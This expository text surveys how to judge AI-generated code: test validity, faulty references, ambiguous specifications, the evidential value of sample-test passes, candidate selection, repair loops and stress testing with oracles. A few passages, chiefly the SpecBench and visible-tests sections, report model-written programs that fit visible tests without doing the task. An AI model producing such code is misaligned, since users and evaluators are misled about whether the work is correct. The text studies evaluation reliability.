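Kattis requires at least one validator for every problem. Even experts need them, since a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an invalid test. Automatically generated tests are invalid much more often. CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems, obtained most of its tests by altering existing inputs. When Wang and colleagues ran validators on its 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1% passed. For example, a small change to the input of an ordering problem can make two items depend on each other, leaving no valid order for a correct program to print.

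Wang and colleagues examined 10,166 problems and found that over 4,000 had tests that rejected at least 90% of the correct programs as well as at least 90% of the wrong ones. They attribute this mainly to invalid inputs and missing checkers.

Invalid inputs can also make a test suite seem better at rejecting wrong programs than it is. When Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs that earlier validators had missed, the share of wrong programs rejected fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

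A validator can be too loose or too strict. One that requires at least two numbers would discard the list `[-5]`, which is a test that C fails. Running the validator on the sample inputs reveals some of these errors, but not a constraint that the validator's author forgot. Other constraints are hard to check, such as a guarantee that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once.

The code in a prompt may also determine which inputs are permitted. HumanEval problem 50 supplies a function that encodes text by shifting letters and asks for a function that decodes the result. Usami and colleagues describe a program that left non-alphabetic characters unchanged and failed because its output differed from the reference's on an input containing spaces. The encoder turns every character into one of 26 lowercase letters, so it could not have produced that input.

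### How often the whole judge is wrong

The inputs, the validator and the checker together judge programs, and evaluators can measure their errors using programs with trusted verdicts. *AutoCode*, which uses language models to write all three parts, treats the official contest judges' verdicts as correct. Its false accept rate is the share of officially wrong programs that the tests accept, and its false reject rate is the share of officially correct programs that they reject.

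To build a validator, a model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a constraint. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. The system chooses the checker the same way, testing three versions on 40 outputs with known verdicts.

The researchers compared the result with four existing collections, including TACO and HardTests, on 7,538 problems. They used 195,988 programs written by people, half of them correct.

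| Source of the tests | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| *AutoCode* | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Every collection rejected correct programs more often than it accepted wrong ones. After removing invalid inputs and supplying better checkers, Shi and colleagues got much lower false reject rates for CodeContests, about 1% on ordinary problems and 15% on those with special judging rules. This suggests much of the 46.3% came from bad inputs and missing checkers. But they also found a rate under 4% for CodeContests+, whose inputs were nearly all valid to begin with, while *AutoCode* reported 31.6%. The two studies used different selections of problems and programs, and probably different execution settings, so part of the gap may not come from the tests.

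On a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, this time with programs written by language models, *AutoCode* had a false accept rate of 1.3% and a false reject rate of 1.2%. The researchers then removed the step that selects the best of three validators and, in a separate test, the corresponding step for checkers. The false reject rate rose to 1.3% in one case and 1.4% in the other. Both increases are smaller than the 0.3-point margin of error, so they are weak evidence about the value of the selection step. They are even weaker evidence about the value of validators and checkers in general, because the system still had both. Removing the prompt improvements had a clearer effect, raising the false reject rate to 2.9%.

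Only a quarter of the programs in this set were correct, so even with a false accept rate of 1.3%, nearly 4% of the programs the full system accepted were wrong.

### When the reference is wrong

A reference solution that gives wrong answers can make the harness reject correct programs. EvalPlus found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions and corrected them in HumanEvalPlus, its extended version of the benchmark. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) shows an incorrect test from MBPP.

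Usami and colleagues ran all 164 reference solutions in HumanEvalPlus through the benchmark's own tests, and 163 passed. The exception was HumanEval/32, where the task is to find a value of *x* at which a given polynomial equals zero. A polynomial can have several such values, so the benchmark substitutes the answer into the polynomial and checks that the result is within 10<sup>-4</sup> of zero. The reference solution passed on the 100 original inputs but failed on 7 of the 788 that EvalPlus had added. For one of them it returned about 0.0491, where the polynomial is about -143. A 100-digit calculation confirmed that all seven answers missed the tolerance, and all seven inputs were valid for the task.

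Either the reference or the tolerance could still be at fault. If a polynomial is very steep, a tiny error in *x* changes its value a lot. Where the slope is 10<sup>12</sup>, an error of 10<sup>-15</sup> in *x* shifts the result by 10<sup>-3</sup>, ten times the tolerance. Usami and colleagues did not identify the cause, and for some inputs a computer may be unable to represent a good enough answer. Until the cause is known, a candidate's failure on these seven inputs is weak evidence against it. The researchers cancelled a planned experiment that included the task instead of replacing the task or loosening the tolerance.

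The 163 passes don't prove that those reference solutions are correct. The benchmark generally gets its expected outputs by running the reference, so a reference that always makes the same mistake still passes. HumanEval/32 was the exception because its checker tests a property of the answer and doesn't need the reference. To find errors in the others, someone has to compare them with the specification or with an independent solution.

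Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, did this for a new benchmark of Python tasks. One of them, who had not written the tasks, tried to break the reference and tests for each of 138 tasks. Seven references failed or contradicted their own tests, and 28 test suites required behaviour that the description did not mention. After repairing the tasks, the researchers regraded 1,890 stored programs without changing them:

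- 83 programs that had passed now failed.
- 87 programs that had failed now passed.
- The other 1,720 verdicts, or 91%, stayed the same.

The overall pass rate barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. The models had written these programs from the repaired descriptions, so some programs may have failed the old tests because those tests didn't match the new descriptions. Even so, a stable average does not show that the individual verdicts are correct.

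### A bug or an ambiguous specification?

Even when the reference solution is sound, a mismatch with it may not be a bug. HumanEval/151 asks for the sum of the squares of the odd numbers in a list, ignoring negative numbers and non-integers. One program in Usami and colleagues' study treated 1.0 as an integer because its value is whole. The reference checks the number's type, so it ignores 1.0, which Python stores as a float. For `[1.0, 3.5, -4.6]`, counting 1.0 as an integer gives 1, while ignoring it gives 0. Other programs failed this task on lists containing `True` or `False`, which Python also allows in arithmetic.

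Both readings of "integer" are reasonable, and the prompt's examples contain no decimals to settle which is meant. The failure shows that the program doesn't follow the benchmark's rule, but not that its author misunderstood the task. Candidate C, however, returns 0 for `[-3,-1,-2]`, which contradicts the word "non-empty" in the specification, so no careful reading can justify it.

Before calling a mismatch a bug, an evaluator should therefore rule out an invalid input, a difference within the tolerance and a second reasonable reading. Usami and colleagues did part of this for 34 cases where the expected value in a model's own test differed from the reference's output. Three of the inputs were outside the permitted range and two differences were within the tolerance, which left 29 real disagreements. In one of these, the test was wrong because the expected sum of the character codes of the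 capital letters in `woArBld` was 213 instead of 131. The 213 includes the code for a capital R, which the string doesn't contain.

If the wording may be ambiguous, the evaluator can ask several programmers to solve the task without seeing the reference solution. Disagreement among careful solutions suggests that the specification is ambiguous. Agreement among language models is weaker evidence, because they may share a misreading or have memorized the benchmark's solution. For HumanEval/151, the evaluator could accept both answers, remove the decimals from the tests or add a sentence saying that 1.0 does not count as an integer. Returning 1 for `[1.0, 3.5, -4.6]` would then be a bug, but only in programs written from the new text.

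## What passing the sample tests shows

The sample tests take the least effort to run, because the task statement supplies the inputs and expected outputs. A candidate that fails one is almost certainly wrong, but a candidate that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Where the samples come from

Problem setters write samples to explain the task and show the format of the input and output. A contest problem usually has one to four samples, according to *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), while a larger hidden set of tests covers edge cases and running time. Li, Choi and colleagues built the CodeContests collection for AlphaCode, an early system for solving contest problems. Their paper, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), reports an average of 1.7 samples and 202.1 other tests per problem in the part of the collection reserved for final evaluation.

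A sample that explains a task should be short and typical so that a reader can work through it by hand, but a test must be long, extreme or odd enough to expose a fault. *CP-Agent* (2026) calls a pass on the samples a "weak certificate" because programs routinely pass them and then fail hidden tests on unusual inputs.

A Codeforces problem named Backspace, which Li, Choi and colleagues reproduce, shows how easily samples can fit a wrong rule. Someone types a word letter by letter but may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program has to print YES if this can produce a given target word, and NO otherwise. A careless solver might check only whether the typed word ends with the target:

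```python
print("YES" if typed.endswith(target) else "NO")
```

The first four rows of the table are the problem's sample, and the last is an extra case.

| Typed word | Target | Right answer | Output of the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ababa` | `ba` | YES | YES |
| `ababa` | `bb` | NO | NO |
| `aaa` | `aaaa` | NO | NO |
| `aababa` | `ababa` | YES | YES |
| `abc` | `a` | YES | NO |

In the last case, typing `a` and `b` and then pressing Backspace instead of `c` leaves `a`. The rule gets this case wrong, although it fits all four sample cases and both illustrations in the problem's description.

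Candidate C passes its sample in much the same way. This table follows C and E through the list:

| Number read | -2 | 1 | -3 | 4 | -1 | 2 | 1 | -5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cur` in C | -2 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| `best` in C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| `best` in E | -2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two programs have different best sums only after the first number. Once they reach the 1, their best sums are the same, and both return 6. D also returns 6.

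### From a pass to a probability

How much a pass should raise confidence in a program depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the program is correct before anyone runs the sample. The model's record on similar tasks gives an estimate.
- *s* is the share of correct programs that pass.
- *f* is the share of wrong programs that pass.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, half of them correct. If *s* is 1, all 500 correct programs pass. If *f* is 0.3, so do 150 of the 500 wrong ones. Of the 650 programs that pass, 500 are correct, or about 77%. In general, a share *ps* of all programs are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass, so

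$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

On a harder task, where only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, all 100 pass the sample tests, but so do 270 of the 900 wrong ones. A passing program then has only about a 27% chance of being correct, although the tests reject the same share of wrong programs as before. The next table gives this chance for other values, with *s* still at 1.

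| *p* | *f* = 0.6 | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 27% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 97% | 99% |

Passing the sample tests on an easy task mostly confirms what the evaluator already had reason to believe, that the program is correct. On a hard task, passing can greatly raise the probability that the program is correct, but that probability may still be below one half.

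If 30% of wrong programs pass each of two samples, *f* is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 only if passing one sample makes a wrong program no more likely to pass the other. C passes on every list that contains a zero or a positive number, so a second list of that kind would not expose it.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence

The same reasoning gives the chance that a program is correct after it fails:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

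If every correct program passes, *s* is 1 and the result is zero for any *p* and *f*, as long as some programs fail. A program that fails a sample test may still be incorrect even if the reference solution is wrong, because the sample's answer is part of the specification.

In practice, *s* is slightly below 1, because an extractor can damage a program or a comparator can be too strict. Suppose the harness rejects 2% of correct programs and *f* is 0.3. If half of the model's programs are correct, a program that fails the samples has about a 3% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct, the chance is about 20%. When a strong model fails a sample on an easy task, it is worth checking the harness before attributing the failure to the model.

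Some of these errors come from problems with several right answers, because the sample shows only one. When Li, Choi and colleagues entered AlphaCode's programs in simulated contests, they changed the sample outputs of such problems to the most standard answer. They acknowledge that this gave their system a slight advantage.

Running the samples can catch many faults. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 rejected submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 from human contestants of similar rating. The model had 45 more submissions that compiled but failed the problem's samples, so at least 36% of its rejected programs had this fault. Human contestants can run the samples before they submit, but o3-mini could not run code in this evaluation. Zheng and colleagues expected models with terminal access to make far fewer of these mistakes.

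### Measured values

Studies measure different parts of the formula, and several quite different quantities go by the name "false positive rate".

AlphaCode's largest model wrote a million programs for each of 117 problems, and on average 0.73% of them passed the samples. Even if all the passing programs had been wrong, *f* would have been below 0.01, far less than the 0.3 used above. A pass was still weak evidence, because correct programs were even rarer. For example, if one program in 1,000 had been correct, a passing program would have had a 14% chance of being correct. At least one program passed the samples on 92.3% of the problems, but the full system solved only 34.2% with ten submissions per problem.

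The low *f* partly reflects how bad most of those programs were. Current models make fewer gross errors, and a wrong program like C, which fails only on one kind of list, is much more likely to pass a sample than a grossly wrong one. So *f* may well rise as models improve, even as a passing program becomes more likely to be correct.

The false positive rates in the AlphaCode paper measure the chance that a program is wrong given that it passes, so they depend on *p* as well as on the tests and are not values of *f*. For each of several datasets, Li, Choi and colleagues took 50 problems that a smaller model had solved according to the dataset's full set of tests, and examined one accepted program for each. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong for APPS, 30% for HumanEval and 62% for the raw form of CodeContests. Generating more tests and dropping poorly tested problems reduced the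 CodeContests rate to 4%. All these rates are for full test suites, which averaged about 8 to 21 tests per problem for the three high rates. One or two sample tests would presumably have let through more wrong programs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports *f*, the share of incorrect solutions that pass, again for full test suites. On average, 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all the original tests, and 2.11% still passed after the researchers added more tests. If one program in ten is correct and all correct programs pass, a program that passes has a 57% chance of being correct at the first rate and an 84% chance at the second.

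To measure *f* for a small set of tests, an evaluator needs programs known to be wrong. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), the researchers collected three to eight wrong programs for each of 180 tasks and calculated the share that failed at least one test in a set of three. This share, which they call fault detection, is 1 − *f*. They used only tasks where some sets of three detected more faults than others, since the choice of tests can matter as much as their number. But most of the wrong programs were altered copies of the reference solution, and a language model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

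Recent results for stronger models look much better than AlphaCode's. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examines pools of candidate programs written for the same problem. In 465 pools, two or more programs tied for the highest score on the public examples. The table shows how many of these pools contained only correct programs, only wrong ones or a mixture.

| Programs considered | All correct | Mixed | All wrong |
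|---|---|---|---|
| Every program in the pool | 358 | 81 | 26 |
| Only those tied for the highest public score | 426 | 13 | 26 |

The public examples removed every wrong program from 68 of the 81 mixed pools. They could not help in the 26 pools without a correct program. Choosing by public score gave a correct program in 435 of the 465 pools, or 93.5%. The other 6.5% is not exactly the share of passing programs that were wrong, because the highest-scoring program did not always pass every public example. Much of the high success rate is also due to the model, since most pools contained only correct programs.

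A pass can mean much less on larger jobs. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding jobs, includes a program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests used the specified features together, without adding new requirements, and the program's parts worked only separately.

On *OJBench* (2025), a set of contest problems, every model's score fell as the researchers used more tests. Adding tests cannot raise a score, because a program must pass all of them to count as correct, but the decline shows that smaller test sets had accepted wrong programs from both strong and weak models.

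### Discarding and grouping candidates

Even weak evidence is useful when a model can write many programs and submit only a few. The AlphaCode paper reports that Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems in APPS with one program per problem. When the researchers generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the sample tests and submitted one of the rest, the figure rose to 22.78%. Submitting all 1,000 would have solved 25.02%, so filtering with the sample tests achieved most of the possible gain. These scores rely on the APPS tests, however, and probably count many wrong programs as correct.

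Filtering removed about 99% of AlphaCode's programs but could still leave thousands per problem, many of them equivalent. Li, Choi and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs, ran the remaining programs on them and grouped those with identical outputs. They submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, because the programs are only compared with each other, and even invalid inputs can help separate them. With a million programs per problem, grouping raised the share of problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%.

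Wrong programs sometimes fail in the same way, which weakens the case for starting with the largest group. That approach relies on correct programs agreeing and wrong ones differing. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from two small open models on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. About 77% of one model's failed programs and 78% of the other's gave the same wrong output as an earlier attempt at the same problem. A large group may therefore reflect a common misreading of the task.

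S\*, a system that Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe in *S\**, also groups programs by their outputs but does not rely on the size of the groups. It compares them in four steps:

1. A language model writes test inputs, and the system runs every remaining program on them.
2. The system puts programs with the same outputs into one group.
3. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each. The language model writes inputs intended to make the two behave differently, sees what both programs actually return and picks the better one.
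4. The group with the most wins supplies the final program, which the system chooses at random from its members.

Suppose C, D and E have all passed the `max_subarray` sample. On `[-3,-1,-2]`, C returns 0 and the others return -1, so C forms one group and D and E form another. The language model only has to decide whether 0 or -1 fits the task, rather than work out the largest sum from scratch. If it chooses correctly, the system picks D or E at random. It may pick the slow one, because short lists don't reveal the difference in speed.

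Li, Cao and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench problems with eight programs per problem. In every column below, the system first filtered the programs by the public tests. It then chose at random among those that passed, asked a language model to compare them, or used the method above.

| Model | Public tests only | Language model as judge | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.3% | 42.3% | 44.5% |
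| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.3% | 68.6% | 69.7% |

The gains over public tests alone range from 2.2 to 5.4 points, so a fair number of pools still contained both correct and wrong programs after those tests. On CodeContests with o1-mini, S\* solved 48.5% of the problems, but choosing a correct program whenever the pool contained one would have solved 58.2%.

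Sample tests are not always available outside contests and benchmarks. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects among candidate programs without them. The system generates inputs automatically, guided by which parts of the code each input reaches, and compares how the candidates behave.

### Using a failed sample to repair a program

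A failed sample test gives a model the input, the correct answer and the program's own answer, which it can use to revise the code. Chen, Xu and colleagues measured how often models repeated a wrong answer when they could see their previous attempt. Adding feedback on that attempt reduced the rate from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over two coding benchmarks and one in mathematics.

S\* revises each program using public tests before comparing programs. It allows up to two rounds of revision and stops early if the program passes. Revision also helped some models without the later comparison. GPT-4o mini's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 40.9% to 51.7% when it revised a single program using the public tests. QwQ-32B-Preview's score fell from 62.1% to 59.3%, perhaps because GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, made the revisions.

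Passing a sample is weaker evidence of correctness once a model has used that sample for repair. If revision continues until every wrong program passes, *f* is 1. If *s* is also 1, the formula reduces to *p*, so the pass adds no information. The repairs may have made more programs correct, which would raise *p*, but passing the sample no longer distinguishes those programs from the wrong ones. S\* therefore needs new inputs for its final choice.

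Many repair systems stop as soon as a program passes the sample tests, but the one in *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues. When a program fails, the model receives the details of the failed test and tries again. When a program passes, the model receives its own solution with instructions to look for missed edge cases, excessive running time and code that just reproduces the sample answers. After four failed attempts in a row, the model starts over without feedback. The process ends after eight passes in a row or 16 attempts in total.

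The researchers also trained small models to revise their work this way. The table shows results for one with 4 billion parameters on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO).

| Method | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.40% | 61.57% | 59.81% |
| New attempts until one passes the samples, up to 16 | 74.25% | 64.71% | 62.32% |
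| Continued checking after a pass | 75.97% | 67.82% | 64.66% |

Continuing to revise programs after they passed the sample tests added between 1.7 and 3.1 points compared with stopping at the first pass. Some passing programs must therefore have contained faults that the model could find when asked to look again. The extra checks rarely spoiled correct programs. On LiveCodeBench v6, a round of revision turned a correct program into a wrong one 0.53% of the time, and too much revision harmed the results on 2.29% of problems.

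### What happens when the model can see the tests

Sample tests normally appear in the prompt, so they influence the program before anyone runs it. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) measured how much visible tests change the results. They used 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, with 854 tests in total, and gave five small and medium-sized models five versions of each prompt. One version had only the task description. The other four added either all the tests or about half of them, with or without an instruction not to use them to write the code. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

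| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

Scores at least doubled when the models saw all the tests, and forbidding their use made little difference. The instruction did affect how much three of the models' programs differed from their original ones. Phi-4's, for instance, differed by about 39 lines on average when it saw half the tests, but by only 16 when the prompt also forbade their use. The models may not have been able to comply fully, because everything in the prompt can affect what a language model writes next.

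The higher scores are hard to interpret because the models had seen some or all of the tests used to grade them. Part of the gain probably came from a clearer specification. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all five models expected an ordinary file path, but the tests used addresses beginning with `file://`. A model that saw the tests could write code to handle those addresses. In another task, the tests included the exact wording of an error message. These improvements are legitimate if the tests match what the user needs, and they suggest that some failures without tests came from vague task descriptions.

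Seeing the tests also did some harm. With all the tests visible, each model passed 213 to 230 individual tests that it had failed before, but failed 32 to 49 that it had passed. In one task, the program had to raise an error when data was missing. OpenCoder did this correctly after seeing half the tests, but after seeing all of them, it copied an empty value from one test and used it as a default, so its program never raised the error. In another task, Phi-4's programs passed in every condition, but it divided its code into four reusable functions only when it had seen no tests.

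In extreme cases, a program fits the visible tests without doing the task at all. One program in *SpecBench* passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Seeing a test can thus help a model write a correct program, but it also makes that test less able to reveal a wrong one. An evaluator can keep the benefit and avoid the problem by showing the model some tests and scoring its program only on the others. Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead graded every program on the full suite, so even when the models saw only half the tests, the scores included those tests.

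## Small tests with independently computed answers

The `max_subarray` sample contains positive numbers, so C passes it. Each additional test needs a correct answer, and working out many answers by hand is slow. If the inputs are tiny, a simple program can compute the answers.

### How the method works

Contest programmers often call this stress testing. It has four steps:

1. Write a program that solves the task in the most obvious way, however slow. This is the oracle.
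2. Generate tiny inputs that the task permits, starting with the smallest.
3. Run the oracle and the candidate on each input.
4. Stop at the first disagreement and report the input and both outputs.

For `max_subarray`, the obvious way is to add up every run and take the largest sum:

```python
from itertools import product

def oracle(nums):
    n = len(nums)
    return max(sum(nums[i:j])
               for i in range(n)
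               for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))

def first_disagreement(candidate):
    for length in range(1, 4):
        for values in product([-1, 0, 1], repeat=length):
            expected = oracle(list(values))
            actual = candidate(list(values))
            if actual != expected:
                return list(values), expected, actual
    return None
```

The loops produce all 39 (3 + 9 + 27) lists of one to three numbers that contain only -1, 0 and 1. C gives a wrong answer on exactly three, `[-1]`, `[-1,-1]` and `[-1,-1,-1]`, so a test of all 39 is certain to catch it. It fails on the first list, `[-1]`, where it returns 0 instead of -1. This failure is easy to understand because a one-number list has only one run to consider.

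D and E match the oracle on all 39 lists, and so does B after renaming. D could serve as the oracle, because its slowness does not matter on short lists. A real harness would also count a crash or a timeout as a mismatch. For a task with several right answers, it would need a checker instead of the equality test.

### The chance that random tests find a fault

Testing every input is possible only if the inputs are very limited. There are about 794 billion lists of nine integers from -10 to 10, so an evaluator would have to pick some at random. If a random test exposes a fault with probability *q*, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tests exposes it is

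$$1-(1-q)^n$$

C fails only when every number is negative. Ten of the 21 integers from -10 to 10 are negative, so a random list of nine is all negative with probability (10/21)<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.13%. A hundred such lists catch C only about 12% of the time. Shorter lists do much better:

| Numbers in each list | Chance that one list exposes C | Chance that 100 lists do | Lists needed for a 95% chance |
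|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | Over 99.99% | 5 |
| 3 | 10.8% | Over 99.99% | 27 |
| 9 | 0.13% | 12% | 2,378 |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 0.004% | About 8.3 million |

Longer lists can be worse at exposing C's fault, because a single zero or positive number anywhere in the list hides it. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing testing tools, reports a similar result for binary search trees, which store values in sorted order. Small trees were generally enough to find the bugs, and for some bugs larger trees did significantly worse. Those bugs appeared only when a test's inputs were related in a certain way, and the tool chose each input independently.

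*q* varies widely between faults. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) examines 226 bugs in optimised tensor programs, which compute large arrays of numbers. All but 13 of the bugs affected every array position that the researchers sampled, so a single check would have found them. The two least widespread bugs affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions, so 100 random checks would find them 26% and 10% of the time, respectively.

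The formula applies only if the tests are independent. For the program with the rarest bug, the researchers checked 9,083 array positions in order without finding the bug. The same number of random checks would almost certainly have found it. The wrong positions were presumably clustered in a part of the array that the ordered search had not reached.

### The small-scope hypothesis

C is a convenient example because its fault appears on the smallest possible list. The small-scope hypothesis is that most faults appear on small inputs, so testing every input up to some small size will reveal a large share of them. Researchers usually credit it to the computer scientist Daniel Jackson and cite *Elements of Style* (Jackson and Damon, 1996), a paper about finding counterexamples to software designs.

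The hypothesis is an observation about typical faults, not a theorem. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) describes a much stronger assumption, the "regularity hypothesis", that if a program passes every test up to a certain size, it passes all tests. Under this assumption, small tests would amount to a proof. Anyone who calls a program correct after small tests is relying on it, and the test results cannot confirm it.

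Marinov, Andoni and colleagues (2003), in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, measured how many faults small tests find. They took ten Java data structures, such as search trees and linked lists, and made 200 to 300 copies of each, with one small change per copy, such as `<` to `<=`. They ran each copy on every valid structure up to a maximum size, which was between four and seven. For eight of the ten data structures, these tests detected over 90% of the altered copies. For the other two they detected 89% and 90%, and at least some of the undetected copies behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught them.

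For search trees with up to seven nodes, the tool generated all 41,300 inputs in under ten seconds. Exhaustive small tests often detected more faults than the same number of random tests with somewhat larger inputs.

One of the altered search trees shows why the size limit matters. The change was inside a loop and has no effect until the loop runs a second time. The loop runs at most once for trees of up to four nodes, but with five nodes the altered program never stops. The smaller trees executed every line of the function, so full line coverage did not guarantee that the tests were large enough.

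These results support the hypothesis for small slips in textbook data structures. A language model's mistakes may be different, particularly when it chooses an unsuitable algorithm. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005) tried the method on a larger program with real faults. NASA used the program, Galileo, to estimate how likely a system with backup parts is to fail. Its input is a diagram of components and the ways they can fail. The researchers used an earlier solver as the oracle, which they had written without optimisations so that it would be easy to check.

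They tested about 250,000 diagrams, covering every one with up to five events and no extra constraints, and some with constraints, and found eight faults in Galileo. In one case, a device had three interchangeable parts, and the failure of the first also disabled the third. The device should have continued with the second part, but Galileo treated the device as broken. Nobody had noticed because the combination was unusual and the resulting estimate looked plausible.

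The researchers could not go much further, because the oracle took two minutes for each diagram with six events and would have needed 355 years to process all of them. They were still less sure than they wanted to be that Galileo was correct on larger inputs. Going further may not always be worth it, though. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), a study of programs in the research language Whiley, found that raising the size limit brought diminishing returns and that testing a random sample of the inputs was a good compromise between speed and thoroughness.

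### What small tests cannot reveal

D passes every small test, because it is slow only on long lists. Other faults can also escape:

- **Memory.** A program that stores the sum of every run needs space for six sums when the list has three numbers, and for 20 billion when it has 200,000. At eight bytes each, that is 160 gigabytes.
- **Recursion.** Python normally stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. A version of `max_subarray` that calls itself once for each number works on short lists and crashes on long ones.
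- **Separate code for large inputs.** A program may add up every run when the list has fewer than 64 numbers and use a faster method otherwise. Short lists never reach the faster method. The harness can detect this by recording which lines ran.
- **Overflow.** In languages such as C++, a common integer type holds values only up to 2,147,483,647. The sum of a long run can exceed this even if each number is modest.
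- **Extreme values.** Suppose C started its best sum at -100 instead of 0. It would pass all 39 tests and return -100 for the list `[-200]`.

The last two faults do not need long lists. `[2000000000, 2000000000]` exposes the overflow, and `[-200]` exposes the other fault. Short lists can contain extreme values, so it helps to include the smallest and largest permitted numbers when building them. The oracle must not overflow on these numbers, and in Python it does not. The evaluator needs long lists to expose the remaining faults, but the oracle is too slow to compute the answers for lists of that length.

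### Who writes the oracle

The oracle for `max_subarray` is five lines long, and most programmers could write it in a minute. A benchmark with thousands of tasks needs thousands of oracles, so evaluators have tried to generate them with language models. The obvious solution is often much easier to write than the fast one, so checking one model-written program against another is less circular than it might seem.

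In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT that could run code. They asked it to solve problems efficiently and, separately, by brute force with no concern for time. Under either prompt, a correct program counted as a success even if it was slow.

| Problems | Correct when asked for an efficient program | Correct when asked for brute force |
|---|---|---|
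| LeetCode | 41.2% | 88.5% |
| CodeContests | 7.9% | 72.0% |
| HumanEval | 72.5% | 70.1% |

Brute force made no real difference on HumanEval, where the method is usually clear from the description and the problems don't require a clever algorithm. Current models solve many more contest problems directly, so the gap is probably smaller now.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model writes an oracle, and the system replaces it until one passes the sample tests. The model also writes a program that generates random inputs, with each variable limited to a length of 10. One task is to find the shortest time in which a group of mechanics can repair some cars, if a mechanic of rank *r* needs *rn*<sup>2</sup> minutes for *n* cars. There are only 286 ways to divide ten cars among four mechanics, so the oracle can try them all and find the best time, 16 minutes. This input alone showed that a program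 that assigned the cars by a simple greedy rule was wrong. A program based on binary search gave the same answer as the oracle, and LeetCode's judge accepted that program.

On CodeContests, the verdicts from these tests agreed with the official judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the sample tests. The 94.8% may be weak evidence, because only 4.4% of ChatGPT's ordinary attempts at these problems were correct. If the programs in this comparison were similar, a test that rejected everything would have agreed with the judge about 96% of the time. Using the tests to choose one of 20 programs for each problem gave more convincing results. The chosen program was correct on 4.4% of problems with the sample tests, 6.8% with tests whose expected answers ChatGPT had written directly, and 12.0% with tests that used answers from the oracle. Using more than about 30 tests per problem helped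 little.

More recent work also computes expected outputs by running code. *DuET* (2026) combines the result of running a program written by a model with the model's step-by-step execution of pseudocode. It resolves disagreements between the two by a weighted vote.

When an oracle and the program under test disagree, the disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong, no matter who wrote the oracle. Coppit and colleagues found eight faults in Galileo, three in their oracle and three in the formal specification. When two programs disagreed, the researchers asked experts to work out the answer by hand, which was practical because the inputs were small.

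### Agreement without an oracle

A model can also write tests directly, stating both the input and the expected output, but many of these tests will be wrong. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to use them anyway. The same model writes many programs and many tests, and the system groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The system submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

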